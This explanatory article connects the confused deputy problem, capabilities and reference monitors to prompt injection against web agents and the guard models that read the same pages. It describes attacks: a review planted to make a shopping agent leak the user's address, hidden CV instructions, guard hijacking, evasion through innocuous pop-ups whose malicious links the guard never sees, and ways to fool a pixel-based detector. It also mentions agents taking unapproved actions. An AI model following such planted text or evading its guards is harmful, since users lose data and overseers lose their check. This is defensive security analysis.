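# The confused deputy problem and guard models that read the same web page as the agent they watch

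## What are a confused deputy, a capability and a reference monitor?

A web agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. Suppose a user asks one to buy a pair of running shoes. The agent opens a shop's page, which shows the seller's description next to reviews that anybody can post. One reviewer has planted an instruction for AI models to send the customer's address and phone number to another site before paying. A person would skip over the instruction, but the agent reads it together with the user's request and the seller's text, and may follow it.

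This is a prompt injection, which is text or images that an attacker places in content the agent reads to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the leak of a user's API key (a secret string that lets software log in as the user) as an example of the harm. It cites earlier tests in which attack success rates often exceeded 80%, even where developers had fine-tuned the agent or instructed it to resist.

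One response is to add a guard model, a second model that judges whether a page is hostile or an action is acceptable, and whose verdict can stop the agent. Chen and colleagues run their guard beside the agent, on the same HTML and screenshots, and *WARD* (2026) presents another guard that works in parallel with the agent. A guard that reads the same page as the agent also reads the attacker's review. Whether it helps depends partly on questions that computer security researchers asked long before language models existed. Norman Hardy asked in 1988 whose permission a program is using when it acts, and James Anderson asked in 1972 what properties a checking component needs before anyone can rely on it.

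### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and is led into using one party's authority for another party's purpose. The name comes from Hardy's October 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called his account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

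Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler needed permission to write there, so the engineers gave it a "home files license", a mark on the compiler's file that allowed the program to write to files in its home directory.

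SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then tried to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler had the home files license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Many retellings simplify this. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin that borrows Hardy's title, has the compiler update the billing file. In Hardy's version, the compiler had no reason to use BILL, and its license covered the file only because BILL was in the same directory as STAT. A license for STAT alone would have saved the billing records without fixing the fault. Hardy reminds his readers that STAT needs protection too. The compiler needed permission to write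 to STAT to do its work, so a user who named STAT as the debugging file would still have wiped out the statistics.

### Why the compiler could not just check the name

Hardy rejects every version of the obvious fix, which is to have the compiler check the file name before using it. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's current directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler each time another appeared.

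The output code was correct until the engineers added the license for an unrelated purpose. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is not clear what they should have done. Changing the operating system's general rules for opening files did not solve the problem either, because every new permission created a hole in some secure program and every new restriction broke some working one. When Hardy last wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

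He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the license. The programmers intended the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which one a given request relied on. The operating system therefore let the compiler write to BILL, because it checked only whether either authority permitted the write.

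Tymshare's engineers therefore first added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program select one of its two authorities before making a request. A request to open BILL under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. This fixed the compiler, but some other applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities. The system also had permissions unrelated to files, and Hardy and his colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the call to those. The changes it required were scattered across the operating system.

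### Capabilities

Hardy's article is subtitled "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use it whenever it wrote statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a second capability, for the file that should receive it. The compiler would not need to know any file's name. The operating system would not look up permissions at each write, because holding the capability is the permission. A user without access to BILL could not give the compiler a capability for it, so the attack would fail before it reached the compiler.

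A Unix file descriptor, a small number that stands for a file the program already has open, is close to a capability. A program cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a number. It has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another program. The Texas slides rework the Tymshare story using file descriptors. A separate launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's authority, its attempt to open BILL fails.

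Hardy reports that he and his colleagues had feared capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage, but that their capability systems were usually smaller than comparable conventional ones because capabilities replaced several older mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and Key Logic had its own capability-based operating system, KeyKOS, so this account is best read as an engineer's testimony about his own product. His argument about the compiler does not depend on the size claim.

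### Access lists and ambient authority

Most operating systems protect files with access lists instead. An access list stays with the resource and records who may do what to it. For a long time many people regarded access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing the same facts, and it is easy to see why. Both seem to come out of a single table, the access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971. For the Tymshare case the matrix would look like this:

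| | STAT | BILL | The user's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | no access | no access | write |
| The compiler, when that user runs it | write | write | write |

An access list is a column of the table and is stored with the file it covers, while a program's capabilities form a row and are stored with the program.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the supposed equivalence a myth in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). Their main objection is that the table leaves out how a program refers to the thing it wants. Under access lists, a program refers to a file by name, and the permission is stored elsewhere. Names can be passed around freely, so one party can supply the name while another supplies the permission, as happened with BILL. The operating system connects the two only when it checks the request. In a capability, the reference and the permission cannot be separated, a property that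 Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority".

They also introduced the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Such authority applies to whatever a program asks for, without the program saying which permission it is using. They illustrate this with a world without keys, where doors open by magic for people they deem worthy. Similarly, when a Unix program opens a file, it gives a name but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. In the table above, the compiler's row holds permissions from different sources, and the request to open BILL succeeded because one of them happened to allow it.

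A web agent in a logged-in browser is in much the same position. When it clicks a button to buy something, the browser attaches the user's login to the request, regardless of what led the agent to click. Miller and colleagues noted in 2003 that confused deputy problems were common on the web, long before language models began operating browsers.

Capabilities do not prevent confused deputies by themselves. Miller and colleagues point out that a person who tries every key on the ring at each door is no better off than with magic doors. A program has to remember what each authority is for, which requires knowing the context in which it received that authority. Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities make this possible, and that without them a program has nothing to attach the purpose to.

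In July 2026, Karp asked in the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026) whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied with a counterexample in which a program puts its capabilities in a lookup table and lets the client choose one. Mark Miller, first author of the 2003 paper, answered that a deputy is safe if it designates things only by capabilities, but that this is a severe restriction and many normal programs don't meet it. He expects most of them to be safe anyway, although this argument cannot prove it. A web agent falls far short of Miller's restriction because links, addresses, product names and instructions all reach it as text or pixels, which anyone who can write on the page can supply.

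Commenting on the name, Miller wrote that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". This is true of the compiler, which ran exactly as its programmers had written it. The confusion was over authority. With prompt injection, the deputy itself also goes wrong, and the older literature is less helpful on that problem.

### The reference monitor

The reference monitor comes from a different problem. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine and clear every user for the most secret information on it. This doesn't protect against legitimate users who are hostile and can write their own programs. The Air Force asked a panel of specialists for a research plan, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out their recommendations.

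At the centre of the plan is the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do, including whether the user may read, write or execute. Anderson calls the hardware and software that put the idea into practice the "reference validation mechanism", and sets three requirements for it:

- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
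- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the checks for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, with assurance that the tests are complete. Otherwise nobody can know that the checks work correctly in every case.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explains that the continuous checking applies to the operating system as well as to users' programs. He also interprets the size requirement more strictly there, to mean in effect that it must be possible to prove the mechanism correct.

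The requirements are strict because break-in tests cannot prove that a system is secure. At the time, the main way to assess security was to hire a "tiger team" to break in. Anderson notes that no known tiger team had yet failed. His more basic objection is that a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown, because a team can find flaws but cannot show that none are left. The same limit applies to any guard evaluated by test scores.

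Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a simple form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the mechanism. If GCOS III itself is counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too long to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it in several exercises. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other system then on sale.

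The concept also assumes three things that the monitor is not responsible for ensuring: the system identifies each user with certainty, the premises and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works.

Anderson wanted a reference monitor to limit every program to the references authorised for the user on whose behalf it runs. Under that rule, Hardy's compiler could not have overwritten Tymshare's billing records in BILL, because the user had no right to write there. But it could not have written to STAT either, and the compiler needs some authority that its user lacks. Once somebody enters that authority in the table, a monitor that checks only the table will approve the overwrite, even if the monitor is tamper-proof, always invoked and proved correct, because the policy it enforces does not record what each permission is for. Anderson noted a related problem in his second volume.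 In most systems, a service routine could not determine who had called it, and so could not judge whether the request was valid for that caller.

### Language models as "inherently confusable" deputies

Writers on AI agents use Hardy's term in a wider and a narrower sense. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the wider sense, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. The shoe-buying agent is a confused deputy in this sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only when the user asks for something the user has no right to. If R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, the failure occurs when (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent goes ahead. Its example is an employee who asks to see everybody's salary and gets the list because the agent has administrative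 access to the personnel database. The shoe-buying agent doesn't meet this narrower definition, because shoppers may do as they like with their own addresses.

Government agencies also use the term. In joint guidance from May 2026, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe a company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step.

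Hardy's case satisfies the narrow formula, with the compiler as the agent and BILL as the target. The shopping case matches the way Miller and colleagues describe the problem, in which one party designates a resource and another party's authority is used to reach it. The reviewer has no authority over the shopper's data but points the agent at it, and the agent uses the shopper's authority to reach it. So the wider use of the term keeps what matters in the original.

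The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also has this use in mind. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals were wrong to think of prompt injection as similar to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind the form runs part of that text as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

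Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV, and an AI screening system follows it as if the recruiter had written it. But developers have no equivalent of the parameterised query here, because a language model has no built-in line between data and instructions. The developer's instructions and the applicant's CV go into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as developers can eliminate SQL injection. He suggests thinking of it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he argues that they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less harmful.

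Hardy's compiler kept the user's file name separate from the name of the statistics file, but it had no way to pass that distinction on to the operating system. Capabilities provide one. A language model, by contrast, has no dependable distinction to pass on. A developer could give a web agent two clearly labeled capabilities, one for reading the shop's page and one for sending out the shopper's address, but the model would still decide when to use the second after reading text that an attacker helped to write. Capabilities limit what a misled agent can reach, but the agent can still misuse the ones it holds.

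David C bases his argument on how models process text and gives no attack rates. He leaves open how rare developers can make successful attacks by other means. He names several methods researchers are working on, including detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over text in the data that looks like an instruction, and marking which parts of a prompt are data. In his view, all of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. Guards that read a page's HTML, its screenshot or both are a form of detection. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

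David C most strongly recommends deterministic safeguards, ordinary code outside the model that restricts what the system can do whatever the model produces. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had just read a stranger's shoe review could then do only what its owner would let that stranger do. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

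The NCSC gave similar advice in interim guidance of 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. For higher-risk uses, it recommended running agents in sandboxes with access to only the resources a task requires, and it advised using short-lived credentials where possible.

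## How does a guard model decide from a web page whether an agent may act?

A page-reading guard is a guard model whose input includes the page's HTML, its screenshot or both. Google has built one into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks every page Chrome's AI agent sees, while the main model is still planning its next action. If the classifier finds content that deliberately targets the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker acknowledges that the classifier "cannot flag everything", and Chrome combines it with several other defences. The published designs of two research guards, WebAgentGuard and WARD, show in more detail how such a check works.

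### One step of WebAgentGuard

A web agent observes a page, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats. Chen and colleagues built a guard, WebAgentGuard, that adds a check to every turn of this loop.

Suppose the shoe-buying agent has just opened the shop's page with the planted review. The system takes a screenshot and a processed copy of the HTML, which together make up the observation, and sends them to the agent and the guard at the same time, along with the user's request. The agent combines them with its memory of earlier steps and proposes an action, such as clicking "Add to basket". Meanwhile the guard writes out its reasoning and ends with "positive" if it finds a prompt injection or "negative" if it finds none. A gateway between the agent and the browser then applies this rule:

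eₜ₊₁ = T(eₜ, aₜ) if gₜ = 1, or if gₜ = 0 and hₜ = 1

eₜ₊₁ = END otherwise

- eₜ is the environment at step t (the browser and the site it shows), and eₜ₊₁ is the environment one step later.
- aₜ is the action the agent proposes.
- T gives the new environment that results from carrying out the action.
- gₜ is the guard's verdict, with 1 for permission and 0 for refusal.
- hₜ is 1 if the user approves the action after the guard has refused it.
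- END means that the task stops.

Since gₜ is always 0 or 1, the condition for acting reduces to "gₜ = 1 or hₜ = 1", meaning that either the guard or the user can approve the action. The system asks the user only after an alarm, so if the guard misses an injection, nothing else in this design checks for it.

### The guard permits an action it has not seen

Chen and colleagues write the verdict as gₜ = G(obₜ), where G is the guard model and obₜ is the observation. The guard's prompt also contains the user's request, I, so G(I, obₜ) would be more exact. *WARD* uses a formula of that form. Neither formula includes aₜ, the proposed action.

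On the shoe page, the guard therefore gives the same verdict whether the agent proposes to add the shoes to the basket or to type the shopper's address into a stranger's form. If the guard misses the planted review, the gateway will run either action. If the guard flags the review, the gateway will hold both, even if the agent had ignored the review and was doing what the user wanted.

The agent's action also depends on earlier pages. In the same notation, the agent updates an internal state, sₜ = U(I, sₜ₋₁, obₜ), and picks its action from that state. The guard doesn't receive sₜ₋₁, which holds the agent's memory of previous pages. An instruction that the guard missed on one page could stay in that memory and cause a harmful action several pages later, when the current page contains nothing to flag.

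The guard works without seeing the agent's action to save time. The two can then run side by side, and a step takes only as long as the slower one. Chen and colleagues measured 2.15 seconds for the version of their guard with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 3.24 seconds for the 8-billion version. The agents took between 5.43 and 7.74 seconds to produce an action, so the guard finished first. If the guard had to wait for the action, a step with the fastest agent and the larger guard would take 8.67 seconds instead of 5.43.

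*OSGuard* (2026) accepts that delay. Its guard checks the actions of agents that operate a computer. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the guard blocks the action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state.

*WARD* measured WebAgentGuard again and did not reproduce its speed advantage. WebAgentGuard's two versions took between 8.8 and 10.0 seconds per step on the same type of graphics processor as in the original measurements. The paper does not explain the difference. At that speed, an agent that needs 5.43 seconds per step would wait about four more seconds for permission each time.

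### Why not let the agent watch for attacks itself?

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent's reasoning is too closely tied to finishing the task, and that it puts following instructions ahead of analysing whether they are safe. A separate guard has no task to finish, so the goal of finishing one cannot influence its verdict.

Their experiments give this some support. They tested two agents on VPI-Bench, a benchmark whose pages and messages display malicious instructions. On an imitation of Amazon, attacks on a Browser-use agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded 96.5% of the time with no defence, 93.0% with a warning added to the agent's own instructions, and 22.8% with GPT-4o as a separate guard that had no special training. For the other agent, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning raised attack success on the same site from 31.7% to 42.2%, while the GPT-4o guard reduced it to 10.6%.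 Because GPT-4o is a different model from either agent's, the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from using a separate guard, but they suggest that a second model can catch attacks that a warned agent still follows.

### Training WebAgentGuard

To make training pages, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5 to design websites on 164 topics in 230 visual styles. They kept the visible text and removed scripts, styling and tag attributes, which make the input much longer. These pages were the harmless examples. For the hostile ones, they inserted instructions at random positions in the HTML and took new screenshots. The instructions came from Stanford Alpaca, a general dataset for training language models to follow requests.

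An Alpaca instruction is out of place on a shop's page but is usually not an attempt to steal anything. The training therefore mainly teaches the guard to notice text meant to give the agent a task, whatever the task is. This may be why general models did so badly on the resulting test set. GPT-4o flagged 40.2% of the injected pages in that set but 78.4% of those in VPI-Bench, where the instructions are openly malicious.

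In the first of two training stages, supervised fine-tuning, the guard learned to imitate 1,921 worked examples, each with a chain of reasoning and a verdict. The researchers gave GPT-5 the correct verdicts, told it to write the reasoning as if it did not have them, and discarded examples that gave them away.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 3,454 examples. The guard made five attempts at each page, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it had the required format and the right verdict, and 0 otherwise. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

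Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. A correct answer counts for more when most of the others are wrong. If all five attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. When the researchers skipped the first stage for the 8-billion-parameter model, it could not produce the required format, so every attempt earned zero reward and the model did not improve.

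Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on worked examples. On VPI-Bench, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's recall, the share of attacks it flagged, from 42.2% to 84.3%. Reinforcement learning added about three percentage points.

### What it caught

On 1,000 pages made the same way as the training data, half of them containing injections, the 8-billion-parameter guard missed eight of the 500 injections (98.4% recall) and raised no false alarms. Its recall was lower, at 87.58%, on VPI-Bench, which was not used for training.

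The guard did even better when it ran alongside an agent. Attacks on the undefended Browser-use agent succeeded 84.2% to 96.5% of the time on imitations of Amazon, Booking and the BBC, but none succeeded with the 8-billion-parameter guard. An attack can fail even if the guard misses the page, because the agent may not follow the instruction. The choice of sites also mattered: when *WARD* added pages from VPI-Bench, attacks got past the same guard in 7.7% of cases on messaging pages and 8.9% on email pages.

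In the failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the guard identified the injected instruction early in its reasoning and then lost track of it. In one case, a user wanted affordable glasses, and the page offered a downloadable script that would supposedly find low prices. The guard reasoned that the offer supported the user's request and answered "negative". Knowing the user's request normally helps a guard see that an instruction is out of place, but here it gave the guard a reason to accept one.

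### WARD

Many of the same researchers later built WARD. According to *WARD*, earlier guards were trained on too narrow a range of websites and often mistook ordinary instructions, such as those in tutorials and support pages, for attacks. WARD's main training set has 177,585 samples (86,783 of them malicious), compared with about 5,400 for WebAgentGuard.

The samples come from two kinds of source. For one, an agent carried out harmless tasks on 709 real web addresses while the researchers recorded the pages, and they then added attacks as pop-ups, banners, alerts and similar elements. For the other, they built ten imitation platforms, including email, messaging, social media and shopping sites, and put the attacks in the places where users or sellers write. The planted shoe review would fit the second kind. The attacks had six types of goal:

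- stealing the user's information
- carrying out an unauthorised action
- producing content that breaks a policy
- manipulating a single step in the interface
- altering the agent's memory
- making the agent worse at its task

The researchers also inserted harmless text through the same channels, so that a guard could not simply learn that every pop-up is an attack.

WARD outputs its reasoning, a one-sentence description of the attacker's goal, the location of the injection (HTML, screenshot, both or none) and a label of "malicious" or "benign". A developer can use the first three to see what set off an alarm, but the goal and location are the model's own predictions from the page. The guard makes these predictions without information about the agent's next action.

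The guard model has two versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. After the main training set, both went through two more stages, one on pages written to dictate the guard's verdict and one on attacks that another model kept rewriting until they succeeded. In the last stage, a correct label earned a reward of 1 if the location was also correct and 0.5 if not.

On 3,000 test samples from websites and platforms kept out of training, the smaller version missed 6 of 1,500 attacks and wrongly flagged 14 of 1,500 harmless samples. The paper also tested WARD and WebAgentGuard on four outside collections: Popup (pop-up windows), EIA (malicious elements added to web forms), WASP (posts on Reddit and GitLab) and VPI-Bench. The table gives recall in percent.

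| Collection | WebAgentGuard 8B, original paper | WebAgentGuard 8B, retested in *WARD* | WARD 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popup | 90.18 | 76.14 | 100 |
| EIA | 93.71 | 84.72 | 100 |
| VPI-Bench | 87.58 | 78.10 | 100 |
| WASP | not tested | 58.33 | 100 |

Each team built its own Popup pages, which could explain some of the difference in that row. *WARD* gives no reason for the lower figures on EIA and VPI-Bench. With WARD running next to either of two agents, no attack in VPI-Bench succeeded on any of the five sites. WARD took about 2.4 seconds per step, less than any of the agents it was timed against.

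These are strong results on attacks that someone had written down in advance. Tri Cao, a lead author of both guard papers, also led the work on VPI-Bench, so tests by other groups deserve extra weight. *WARD* excludes attacks that steer the agent through imperceptible changes to a page's pixels, without any readable instruction.

### What each guard can see

Guards can only judge the evidence they receive, and this differs from one design to the next.

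| Guard | User's request | Page text or HTML | Screenshot | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard | yes | visible text | yes | no |
| WARD | yes | text and tag names | yes | no |
| BrowseSafe | no | raw HTML | no | no |
| SnapGuard | no | no | yes | no |

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) presents a guard that reads the raw HTML, including comments and hidden fields that don't appear on the screen. It splits a long page into chunks and classifies them in parallel. If any chunk looks malicious, the system withholds the whole page and gives the agent a placeholder explaining what happened, so the agent can change course. At a threshold chosen for a 1% false positive rate, the guard caught 84.1% of the attacks in its own test set, and it ran in under a second. But it cannot read text inside an image. In *WARD*'s tests, it flagged 94.77% of the EIA attacks, which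 are in the HTML, but none of the Popup attacks, which appear only in the screenshot.

SnapGuard has the opposite limitation. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, designed it for agents that work from screenshots alone, and it uses two inexpensive signals instead of a large model. The first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

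Here x is the screenshot in grey tones, ∇x is the change in brightness at a pixel, and E is the average over all pixels. Busier pages have a higher φ. Du and colleagues observed that injected content tends to make screenshots smoother, so SnapGuard treats a value below 4,450 as suspicious. For the second signal, it extracts text from the original image and from a copy with the near-white areas inverted to reveal faint writing. It then searches the text for phrases such as requests for passwords or invitations to click a link. Across eight kinds of attack, SnapGuard detected 66% on average, with a false positive rate of 9%, and took 1.81 seconds per image.

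Reading both the HTML and the screenshot closes these two gaps, but the guard may still miss the part that matters. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested guards on pop-ups with ordinary wording, such as one saying that the user's session has expired, with a button to sign in again. Only the button's destination is malicious, and it does not appear in the screenshot. They counted an agent as compromised if it typed into the attacker's sign-in form, requested the attacker's file or granted the attacker permission.

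The attack succeeded in 89.3% of runs with a browser-use agent and no guard, and in 88.7% or 87.0% with WARD, depending on the version. The pages were fixed, and nobody had adapted them to WARD. Several defences in the same study cut attack success to nearly zero on VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the malicious request openly.

The way WARD prepares the HTML probably contributes to this. It keeps the text and tag names, but a link's destination is stored in a tag attribute, so the guard most likely never receives it. The guard is left with a notice that an honest website could also show.

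SnapGuard did much better on the same pages, with compromise in 15.9% of runs. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that this was mostly because plain borders in the screenshots, which were unrelated to the attack, had pushed most pages below its smoothness threshold. They also tested DeAction, a guard that sees the screenshot and checks each proposed action against the user's task. DeAction lowered compromise to 70.4% by blocking some clicks on pop-ups about notifications and browser extensions as unrelated to the task. But it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, where WARD raised none.

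## Is the guard a confused deputy too?

A guard that reads the page can only decide whether the agent's next action runs, and cannot itself buy shoes or send anyone's address. An attacker would still want to control that decision, and the attacker writes part of what the guard reads. The guard is therefore much like Hardy's compiler, which overwrote a file because someone else supplied its name.

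| | Tymshare's compiler | Web agent | Page-reading guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it authority | Tymshare, through the license, and the user who runs it | The user, through a logged-in browser | The developer, who makes the gateway follow its verdict |
| What the authority is | Writing to files in SYSX and to the user's files | Acting on websites as the user | Releasing or holding the agent's next action |
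| What the attacker supplies | A file name | Text or images on a page | Text or images on the same page |
| What the victim loses | The billing records | Data, money or control of an account | The check on an action |

The last row shows one difference between the guard and the other two. The guard's mistake harms the shopper only if the agent also goes wrong. If the guard passes the page with the planted review but the agent ignores the review, the shopper loses nothing.

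The guard also usually holds no credentials. WebAgentGuard, for example, has no login or file access for an attacker to borrow.

The guard differs most from Hardy's compiler in where its authority comes from. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and both had given it some authority. The reviewer on the shoe page gives the guard none. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that has to manage authorities from multiple sources, so a guard whose only authority comes from its developer does not meet their definition. It still resembles the compiler in that one party's input influences how it uses authority granted by another.

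### Browsers as deputies

The agent is a closer match, partly because it works through a browser. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, a page on the website of a capability project, compares browsers with Hardy's compiler. A browser acts for the user, with the user's passwords, and also for the websites whose pages it displays. When it sends a request, it cannot specify which of them it is acting for.

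Attackers exploit this in cross-site request forgery, where a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser adds the visitor's cookies, so the request looks genuine. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, by Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, also attributes these attacks to ambient authority, which turns browsers into confused deputies.

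The usual defence is to put an unguessable secret in the site's own form and reject any request without it. The secret works like a capability, because a hostile page that doesn't know it cannot produce a valid request. But it does not stop a misled web agent, because the agent submits the site's own form, which already contains the secret.

In *ACLs Don't*, Close (2009) traced the browser attacks to a general fault in access lists. He argues that they cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. An IEEE security conference rejected the paper, but the point about lost information applies well to a guarded agent. The gateway receives "allow" without a record of whose words produced that verdict. WARD adds an explanation and a location, but the same model writes them after reading the same page,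 so an attacker who controls the verdict may control the explanation too.

### Hijack and evasion

An attacker can get a hostile page past a guard by hijacking the guard or evading it. In a guard hijack, the guard follows instructions on the page about what verdict to give. In guard evasion, the guard follows its original instructions but classifies the hostile page as harmless.

*WARD* trains the guard against hijacking and evasion separately. For hijacking, which the paper calls "prompt injection on guard", the researchers added text aimed at the guard to 10,500 malicious samples, so that each page attacked both the agent and the guard. They mixed in 10,500 harmless samples to limit false alarms. The later stage addresses evasion with constantly rewritten attacks.

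Hardy's diagnosis fits the hijack fairly well. The guard should take instructions from its developer and treat the page as evidence, but both reach it in one prompt, and it has no dependable way to keep them apart. The CV screening system that David C describes fails in this way, and the applicant needs only a favourable verdict from it.

In evasion, the guard follows its developer's instructions without any such mix-up but reaches the wrong answer. For example, it may pass a pop-up about an expired session because an honest site could show the same notice. A person who saw only the screenshot might make the same mistake.

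An attacker can evade a guard without tricking it into following instructions. SnapGuard's smoothness score, for example, is calculated from pixels, so it cannot follow instructions written on the page. An attacker can still raise it by making the page look busier.

Some cases are harder to classify, such as a notice claiming that a security team has approved the page. The notice gives no order, but its only purpose is to influence the guard. Under the definitions used here, this is evasion, because a guard that accepts the claim has misjudged false evidence.

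Capabilities solve neither problem inside the guard, just as they cannot stop a misled agent from misusing the capabilities it holds. They keep a program's authorities separate, which helps when the program has correctly determined what to do but has no way to express it. The guard can express its verdict, but it has reached the wrong one.

### What the formal definition implies

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) tests the claim that capabilities prevent these attacks. Its model is a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner. Code can write to a location only if it has at least the owner's authority. A program consists of several pieces of code with different levels of authority, and the attacker may supply any code for one of them.

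Let r be a location that the attacker wants to change. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker inserts, at least one of these statements is true of every such r:

- Any other attacker code would have left r with the same final value.
- The attacker, using only its own authority, could have put that final value in r directly.

An attack on r is a confused deputy attack only if the attacker's code affects r and the attacker could not have written the value directly.

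A simplified version of Hardy's compiler fails this test under access lists. The attacker names a file it isn't allowed to write to, and the compiler fills that file with output that depends on the attacker's source code. The same program passes under capabilities, because the attacker has no reference to such a file to give the compiler.

However, Rajani and colleagues also give programs that capabilities do not protect. This is one of them in simplified notation:

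if x then p := 41 else p := 42

The attacker can write to x but not to p. The trusted code already has permission to write to p, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a reference. By setting x, the attacker chooses what the trusted code writes. Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, and capabilities don't stop it.

A guard that reads the page has the same structure. The guard's judgment of the page takes the place of x, the gateway's permission takes the place of p, and "allow" and "hold" take the place of the two numbers. The attacker never accesses the gateway directly but can influence which value the guard sends to it.

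Even a perfect guard fails a strict reading of the definition. Suppose a guard flagged every hostile page and passed every harmless one. An attacker couldn't set the verdict directly, but could still get "hold" by writing a hostile page and "allow" by writing a harmless one, so both statements in the definition would be false. The definition tests whether the attacker has influence, and a guard that judges pages must let their content influence its verdict.

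Rajani and colleagues allow for legitimate influence through endorsement, in which a programmer marks code that is meant to accept the attacker's influence. Their example is a compiler that charges according to the user's source file. The user can change the bill by submitting a different program, as the operator intends. The revised definition leaves endorsed code out of the test. A developer could endorse a guard in the same way, but the definition would then provide no assurance about the guard's verdicts, because hijack and evasion would both take place inside the endorsed code.

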